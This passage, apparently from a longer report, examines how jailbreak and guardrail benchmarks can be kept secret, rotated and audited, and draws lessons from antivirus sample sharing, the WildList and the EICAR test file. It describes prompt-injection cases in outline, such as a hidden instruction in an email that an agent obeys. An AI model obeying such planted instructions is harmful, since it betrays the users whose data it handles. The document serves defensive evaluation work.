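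The episode also illustrates why a ban should cover only the test items, because a developer that obeys a broader ban may build a worse guardrail.

Rotation replaces some test items at regular intervals, so that tuning a model to old ones brings little benefit. Maintainers can move retired attacks that are safe to publish to a public library. Rotation requires a constant supply of new attacks and, like garak's new versions, makes scores harder to compare over time. In Goel and colleagues' results, some techniques sharply lowered the share of safe replies, while one had almost no effect overall. Replacing a strong technique with a weak one could therefore make an unchanged model appear to improve.

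The organisers can correct for this by running both the old and new sets on a few unchanged open-weight models. If those models' scores also rise, the new set is easier. This roughly doubles the testing needed for the reference models, but without it a trend across several years is hard to interpret.

### Who audits a secret test

Anyone can inspect a public benchmark and point out badly labelled prompts, but outsiders have to trust the organisers of a secret one. Small studies can have the same problem. Young withheld the detailed attack templates, so readers can't judge how many of the new prompts resemble the vendor's ambiguous question.

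Goel and colleagues include staff from Google, Amazon and NVIDIA, which all develop models that a benchmark like this could grade. Their expertise is useful, and MLCommons opens its working groups to anyone. But a participant who knows the hidden prompts could pass them to colleagues, or argue for including attack techniques that their employer's models resist. The plan for the benchmark includes an audit lead, an internal audit of each release and a confidential channel for concerns. These controls are sensible, but an internal audit can't fully reassure a company that suspects its competitors helped write the test.

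An outside auditor could review a random sample of the prompts under a confidentiality agreement, check the labels and rerun part of the test. The auditor should have no financial tie to the companies being graded, so it would probably be a university or a government institute. It should also confirm that customers get the same version of the model that was tested, since at least one antivirus company has submitted a product for testing that was configured differently from the one it normally supplied.

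Organisers can make some cheating detectable without revealing any prompts. Before testing begins, they can publish a hash of the test set, a short code that is calculated from the file and changes if anyone alters a single character. When they publish the retired set, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the organisers didn't swap prompts after seeing the results. Goel and colleagues already list hashes among the records that an auditor should receive. A hash doesn't prove that the prompts were fair or that nobody leaked them. Outsiders need to read the retired sets to check that, so organisers should publish as many retired items as they safely can.

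### An experiment to separate overfitting from difficulty

Researchers could test whether publication leads to fixes by publishing a random half of a set of attacks. This would also avoid the main problem with Young's comparison. They would need to randomise techniques as well as wordings to distinguish the kinds of overfitting.

Suppose they collect 40 unpublished techniques with mild payloads and write 20 wordings of each, making 800 attacks. They choose 20 techniques at random and publish ten wordings of each. This leaves 200 published attacks, 200 unpublished wordings of the published techniques, and 400 attacks that use unpublished techniques. They run all 800 against several guardrails before publication, to confirm that the groups are about equally difficult, and again after each developer's next release. The invented figures below assume that half of all attacks succeeded at first,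 and show how the later success rates would differ depending on how a developer responded.

| Developer's response | Published wordings | Unpublished wordings of published techniques | Unpublished techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Memorised the published wordings | 5% | 50% | 50% |
| Learned to recognise the published techniques | 5% | 10% | 50% |
| Made a general repair | 5% | 10% | 15% |

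The attacks were randomly split into published and unpublished groups, so differences in difficulty are unlikely to explain a gap in results between them. Some wordings in both groups should avoid the technique's typical phrase, to test whether a guardrail has learned the technique or only the phrase. Every attack also needs a harmless counterpart, to detect a guardrail that blocks all role-play.

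The researchers would need to send the unpublished attacks to hosted models sparingly, or test guardrails they can run themselves. They should also add new techniques before adding more wordings of existing ones, because wordings of the same technique tend to succeed or fail together. If success rates typically differed by about 20 points from one technique to another, a comparison between two groups of 20 techniques would have a margin of error of about 12 points. That is precise enough to detect a drop as large as Qwen3Guard's, but not a gap of 6.5 points.

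A smaller version of the trial could produce results within weeks. A laboratory could train one copy of an open guardrail on the published attacks and another on an equal number of unrelated ones, then test both on attacks neither had seen. It could also train ten copies with different random settings, choose the one that scored best on the published attacks, and measure how far its score fell on the unseen ones. This would show how much overfitting each practice can cause, but only the longer trial, with real releases, could show how much developers actually overfit.

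## What antivirus signature sharing shows about copying and free riding

Antivirus companies have shared virus samples with competitors since about 1990. They had trouble with copying, free riding and products tuned to known attacks long before guardrail models existed.

Antivirus companies share three kinds of material. A malware sample is a copy of a malicious file. A signature is a pattern that a scanner looks for. In early scanners, it was a portion of a virus that uniquely identified that virus, according to Network Computing's *Early Days On The Antivirus Front*. A detection verdict is a scanner's conclusion that a file is clean or malicious, often with the name of a malware family.

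| Shared material | Closest AI counterpart | What a recipient can do with it | Main risk of sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware sample | Jailbreak text | Study the attack and build its own defence | Attackers may get a working attack |
| Signature | Filter rule | Block the same attack at once | Attackers learn what to change |
| Detection verdict | Guardrail model's label | Adopt the conclusion without any analysis | Recipients copy mistakes |

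A company that analyses a sample itself may notice that the file is harmless. If it copies another company's verdict instead, it can't tell whether the verdict is right, because verdicts come without reasons.

### A closed circle of researchers

In December 1990 a group of antivirus researchers formed CARO, the Computer Antivirus Research Organization, and exchanged live viruses among themselves. In *CARO*, Skulason (1994) describes meetings where one member brought a portable server and the others connected their laptops to upload and download samples. CARO had fewer than ten members at the start and nearly 30 by 1994. Members voted on each applicant, and any member could veto an application. They rejected virus writers, people who distributed viruses freely and people who only wanted to collect them. Applicants known to few members usually failed too, because too many members abstained.

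The arrangement seems to have improved protection. In the early 1990s, virus writers began making viruses that changed with each generation, so simple signatures no longer matched them. According to Network Computing's account, a personal recollection with no figures, cooperation within CARO closed this detection gap within weeks.

This secrecy hurt outsiders. Skulason concedes "a grain of truth" in complaints that the group was elitist. Sixteen years later, *Test Files and Product Evaluation* (Harley, Myers and Willems, 2010) acknowledged that would-be testers without industry contacts still struggled to get samples. Many turned to public virus exchange sites, which CARO couldn't control. *The WildList* (Bontchev, 1999), a critique by a CARO member, describes an American company where someone downloaded a virus from one of these sites to test antivirus products and accidentally released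 it, infecting 3,500 workstations.

A jailbreak is safer to store than a virus, because it does nothing until someone sends it to a model. Prompt injections are closer to viruses in this respect. If a maintainer asks an AI agent to tidy a library of them, the agent might read one and follow its instructions.

The Frontier Model Forum's private sharing agreement resembles CARO, but the Forum's members are companies. CARO admitted individuals, including university researchers, and members kept their membership if they changed jobs. The Forum could also admit a few independent researchers, who would benefit from the exchange and could tell outsiders how well it worked.

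### The WildList

By the early 1990s there were thousands of known viruses, but only a small share were infecting people's computers. The researcher Joe Wells started the WildList in about 1993 to identify the ones that were. A virus entered the main part of the list when at least two volunteer reporters had confirmed it with samples. Testing organisations certified products that detected everything in the main part. By 2007 the matching set of samples had become the de facto standard for judging scanners, according to Virus Bulletin's *The wild WildList* (2007).

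Companies had good reason to concentrate on the list. In 1999 it contained 200 to 300 viruses, while researchers knew of more than 43,000, so a scanner could pass a test based on it by recognising less than 1% of known viruses. Bontchev reports that one major company publicly said it would concentrate on the listed viruses and treat the rest as secondary. This was partly sensible, because the listed viruses were the ones causing harm. But attackers could freely obtain the unlisted ones. Most products also scored close to 100% on the list, so customers couldn't tell which were better.

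The list also fell behind the threat. In *The WildList is Dead, Long Live the WildList!*, Marx and Dessmann (2007) give figures from AV-Test, the testing company where they worked.

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Average additions to the WildList per month, 1995 to 2007 | 13 |
| New malicious files AV-Test received per month in 2007 | About 225,000 |
| Reporters named on the May 2007 list | 84 |
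| Reporters who had submitted anything that month | 11 |
| Usual delay between the end of a month and publication | About 40 days |

The first two figures exaggerate the gap, because attackers can turn one piece of malware into many different files. The list also accepted only malware that copied itself, and by 2007 most new malware did not. Its maintainers dropped that requirement in 2011, according to Cyren.

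The delays made the tests even easier. Many testers used a list that was already three months old, to give companies time to add missing detections, and a sample could be five months old when a product was tested on it. Such a test mostly measured whether a company had processed the samples it received, and gave little indication of how well its product would have protected customers when the malware was new.

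*AV industry commments on anti-malware testing* (Abrams, 2007) reports that researchers and testers at a 2007 workshop agreed almost unanimously that the WildList no longer measured protection. A Microsoft researcher said companies held on to it because the tests were easy to pass. John Hawes of Virus Bulletin asked why some products then failed every time. AV-Comparatives' *The "undead" WildList* suggests that the failures came from temporary bugs, testers' mistakes and false alarms on clean files, which could also make a product fail.

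Hawes's question suggests that a test on known attacks can identify bad products, even though passing it doesn't show that a product is good. Bontchev recommended using the list only to rule out bad products, and a public attack library can be used the same way. A guardrail that misses year-old jailbreaks is probably poor, but one that catches them all may still miss new ones, as Young's results suggest.

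Marx and Dessmann also proposed a fairer test: running each month's samples against the version of a scanner that customers had at the end of that month, before its maker could have seen the published list. Testers could do the same with any guardrail model they can download, by keeping a dated copy of each version and running it against attacks that became public later. This needs no secret test set, though the developer may have known about some of the attacks before publication.

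### What reporters left out

Many WildList reporters worked for antivirus companies, and a company had little to gain from adding a virus to the list if its own product missed it. Bontchev suspected some companies of withholding reports for this reason, though he had no direct evidence of their motives. He cited a virus that had infected hundreds of sites, including customers of two large companies, without either company reporting it.

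Viruses that every product handled well also disappeared from the reports. Bontchev describes how the antivirus developer Alan Solomon tested this with an old virus that people thought had died out. Solomon released a version of his product that could no longer remove it, and customers soon reported infections. The virus had still been circulating, but users had no reason to report it while their software removed it.

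Maintainers of attack libraries could make the same mistake. If nobody has reported a jailbreak for a year, attackers may have abandoned it, or guardrails may be blocking it every day. Deleting it from the library would be harmless in the first case, but in the second it could let a developer remove the protection without noticing. Developers could show which is true by publishing how often their filters block each known technique.

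### Kaspersky's false detections

The VirusTotal service checks an uploaded file with dozens of companies' scanners and returns all their verdicts. Companies can see what their rivals have flagged, and by the late 2000s some were adding detections because a rival had flagged the file.

The Russian antivirus company Kaspersky demonstrated this to journalists in January 2010. *On the way to better testing*, the company's own account on Securelist, says its staff created 20 harmless files, added false detections for ten of them to Kaspersky's scanner, and uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal. Within ten days, other companies were flagging all ten falsely detected files, and up to 14 companies flagged a single file. A German computer magazine had earlier tried the same thing with one file, and more than 20 scanners flagged it some months later.

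Kaspersky accepted that overcautious software, rather than copying, probably explained some of the results. The ten files without false detections could have shown how much, since a merely overcautious scanner should have flagged them too, but Kaspersky didn't publish the results for those ten files. It also admitted that other companies' verdicts had influenced its own detections.

Kaspersky blamed the way magazines tested products. A cheap test might use a million files, too many to check by hand, so testers treated a file as malicious if enough scanners flagged it. If enough rivals wrongly flagged a harmless file, a company that correctly ignored it lost points, so copying the mistake improved its score.

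Attackers could exploit the same trust. In March 2013, Microsoft's antivirus program began quarantining harmless printer software. According to Reuters, Microsoft found that someone had inserted malicious code into a copy of the software, which led the program to flag the original as well. Microsoft later found thousands of files altered in this way. In 2015, two anonymous former employees told Reuters that Kaspersky had secretly sabotaged rivals with doctored files, which Kaspersky strongly denied. Reuters had no evidence linking the company to the printer incident. Security executives said false alarms had since become less of a problem, partly because companies had stopped accepting one another's verdicts without checking them.

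### Counting votes that aren't independent

Copied verdicts are especially misleading when someone counts them as votes. Suppose a developer runs training prompts through five guardrails and labels a prompt as an attack if at least three flag it. Each guardrail wrongly flags 5% of harmless prompts. If their errors are independent, the vote will wrongly flag only 0.12% of harmless prompts. But if three of the guardrails always give the same label because they learned from the same source, the vote will wrongly flag 5%, which is about 43 times as many and no better than using one guardrail.

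Copying is only one reason scanners agree; another is that some share an engine. *MalDICT* (2023) identified 11 antivirus products that used Bitdefender's engine to varying degrees. For *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, Zhu, Shi and colleagues collected daily verdicts from 65 engines on 14,423 files over more than a year. They found groups of engines whose verdicts were strongly correlated, and evidence that some engines changed their verdicts to match others.

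Joyce, Raff and Nicholas analysed 25 million VirusTotal reports in *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time* (2022). They concluded that direct links such as copying, licensing and shared ownership explain less of the agreement between antivirus products than researchers had assumed. The relationships between products also changed quickly, so a list of related products can go out of date. This limits *ClarAVy* (2025), a labelling tool that uses known links to count matching verdicts from related products as one vote.

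AI guardrails can have similar links. Several may share a base model, a training dataset or an automated judge, and their makers don't always disclose this. Anyone who combines guardrail labels should ask about those links and have people check samples of both the prompts on which the guardrails agree and those on which they disagree.

### VirusTotal's rule on contributing

VirusTotal began in 2004 as an exchange in which antivirus companies supplied scanners and received new malware samples. Some companies later built products that used other scanners' verdicts without supplying a scanner themselves. On 4 May 2016, VirusTotal's *Maintaining a healthy community* announced that scanning companies would have to add their own scanners to the public site to keep receiving antivirus results through VirusTotal's automated service. New scanners also needed a certification or independent review that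 followed the best practices of the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO).

Companies reacted according to their interests. In *All in for security*, Genes endorsed the rule for Trend Micro, an established antivirus company with newer rivals. Five days later, Palo Alto Networks (2016) told its customers that the change would not affect them. In late 2017, VirusTotal (2017) welcomed scanners from two newer companies, TEHTRIS and Cybereason, and said that an AMTSO member was reviewing Cybereason's scanner.

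It is hard to say how much the rule achieved. Joyce and colleagues counted 26 engines on VirusTotal in May 2006 and 57 in May 2016, an increase of about three a year. Zhu and colleagues put the number at more than 70 around 2020, so it seems to have grown at roughly the same pace after the rule as before. The two counts may use different definitions, and the rule may have kept companies from leaving, but the totals don't show a surge of new contributors.

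The rule was well aimed, though, because it applied only to companies that made scanners. Members of the public could still upload suspicious files for free. Its testing requirement was probably hardest on small new companies, which had to pay for a review before they could join.

VirusTotal also reminded companies not to copy one another's detections without checking them. Requiring companies to contribute doesn't prevent such copying, because a company could supply a scanner that mostly repeats other scanners' verdicts.

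### The Cyber Threat Alliance's quotas

The security companies Fortinet, McAfee, Palo Alto Networks and Symantec founded the Cyber Threat Alliance in 2014 to exchange information about attacks. Each member had to contribute 1,000 unique malware samples a day, according to Palo Alto Networks' *CryptoWall 3, the Cyber Threat Alliance and the Future of Information Sharing*, so none could take what others shared without giving something in return.

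The founders soon decided this was too little to matter. By their estimate, attackers created about a million unique pieces of malware a day, so each quota covered 0.1% of the total. In 2015 they had analysts spend 90 days on one criminal campaign that used the CryptoWall 3 ransomware. The analysts identified 839 web addresses that the criminals used to control infected computers, and found that each founding company knew something about the campaign that the others did not.

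This is good evidence that sharing filled gaps in each company's knowledge, but it doesn't show how many attacks the companies stopped as a result. Palo Alto Networks says the members couldn't collect meaningful figures on that. The company later claimed, in *Cyber Threat Alliance Expands Mission Through Appointment*, that the work pushed criminals into releasing a much less successful version of CryptoWall, but it is an interested party.

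The project also showed that counting contributions ignores how useful each one is. One member might supply 100 clues too common to identify any particular attacker, while another supplied the one clue that explained the whole campaign. By 2017 the Alliance had replaced the quota with a minimum of 10,000 points a day. Computerworld Australia's *Cyber Threat Alliance says it's good to share* (2017) reports that a new "observable", such as a malicious file or web address, earned five points, and each piece of context, such as the likely target, earned ten. A member could meet the minimum with 2,000 new observables and no context, or with 223 that each had four pieces of context.

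The Alliance had 12 contributing members by then. Its president, Michael Daniel, said that when the WannaCry ransomware spread that year, members compared notes and quickly realised that none had seen it arrive by email, while other defenders were still searching for the emails.

A daily quota would work badly for jailbreaks, because a language model can write 1,000 rewordings of one prompt in minutes. Antivirus companies also struggled with volume. According to a conference report by Virus Bulletin, researchers found that the companies were swamping one another by sending the same samples repeatedly. The researchers proposed a shared database of hashes, which would catch exact copies but not reworded jailbreaks. A library would do better to reward contributors for finding new techniques, repeating tests on current models and correcting faulty detectors.

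Quotas also exclude small users. AMTSO's *The Real Time Threat List (RTTL)* (2025) describes a sharing platform that gives members full access only if they upload at least 200 samples a day. That is easy for an antivirus company with millions of customers, but a small firm with one chatbot may never find 200 jailbreaks in total. Attack libraries should therefore ask for contributions only from companies that sell scanners or guardrails, much as Sigma's attribution rule mainly affects companies that reuse its detection rules.

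AMTSO reports that its platform receives about 75,000 new samples a month, and that about 30% of new threats appear there before any other source. The 30% figure suggests that sharing warns some defenders earlier, but it doesn't measure how many infections sharing prevents. The monthly total is only about what 12 or 13 companies would upload at the minimum rate, even though it also includes samples from national and regional emergency response teams.

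### The EICAR test file

Few people should handle a live virus to check whether their antivirus program works. In the early 1990s, CARO members created a harmless test file, which EICAR, a European antivirus research organisation, published. The file is a string of 68 characters, short enough for a helpdesk worker to read over the telephone, and it only prints a message when run. Scanners flag it because Harley (2017) and others in the industry have agreed that they should, not because it behaves like malware.

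Spycar's makers, who produced a later set of tests, compared the file to the test button on a smoke detector. Pressing the button proves that the alarm sounds, but not that the detector would detect a fire.

People have often expected the file to do more than this. Harley and colleagues describe an experimenter who changed three letters of its message and complained when only three of nine scanners still detected it. The other six were working correctly, since the specification covers only the exact string.

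Criminals found a more serious weakness when one worm began with the EICAR string and many products identified it as the harmless test file. In 2003 EICAR tightened the definition to allow only spaces and similar blank characters after the string and to limit the whole file to 128 characters.

AI companies could agree on a similar string for guardrail models. A customer could send it to check that the guardrail was connected, that it read uploaded documents as well as typed messages, and that an alert reached the right person. The guardrail should treat an input as a test only if the string is the entire input. Otherwise, attackers would put the string in front of real jailbreaks to pass them off as tests.

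Harmless payloads such as the word "marmalade" can test more than this, because they go with a real attack technique.

| Harmless test | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| An agreed string sent to a guardrail | The guardrail is running and its alerts work | Whether it catches any real attack |
| A jailbreak that asks for a banned but harmless word | The technique can make the model break its operator's rule | Whether the model would help with something dangerous |
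| A hidden instruction to add a harmless word to an email summary | The agent obeys text that it should only read | Whether it would also send out private files |

Harmless payloads work best for testing prompt injections, because an agent that follows a stranger's hidden instruction has a security flaw even if the instruction is trivial. Harmless payloads are least useful for testing a guardrail that looks for harmful content, since it should let harmless requests through. Testing that kind of guardrail requires realistic harmful requests, though the tester can discard the main model's replies or leave the main model out entirely.

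### Where jailbreaks differ from malware

Researchers can usually tell whether a file is malicious by running it on an isolated computer. Zhu and colleagues ran 120 disguised ransomware samples this way to confirm that each still carried out its malicious actions. Jailbreaks are harder to verify because success depends on the model and on who judges the reply. The shared label "jailbreak" alone is therefore less useful than a malware verdict. It should come with the model's name and version, the test date and the reply it is based on, unless that reply is too dangerous to share.

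Jailbreak writers also have more freedom than malware writers. Malware writers can disguise a program, but it still has to carry out the attack on the victim's computer, where a scanner can watch it. A jailbreak only has to get a model to comply, and many different texts can do that. Copied filter rules are therefore likely to go out of date faster than antivirus signatures, so developers gain more from sharing attack texts and training their own defences than from copying rules.

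Finally, people who buy antivirus software suffer when it misses a virus, which gives companies a commercial reason to use whatever their rivals share. But when a jailbreak helps a stranger commit fraud, the AI developer's customers may never notice, and some would prefer a model that refused less. Sharing alone may therefore do less to improve defences against jailbreaks than it did against viruses. Prompt injections are the exception, since their victims are often customers.
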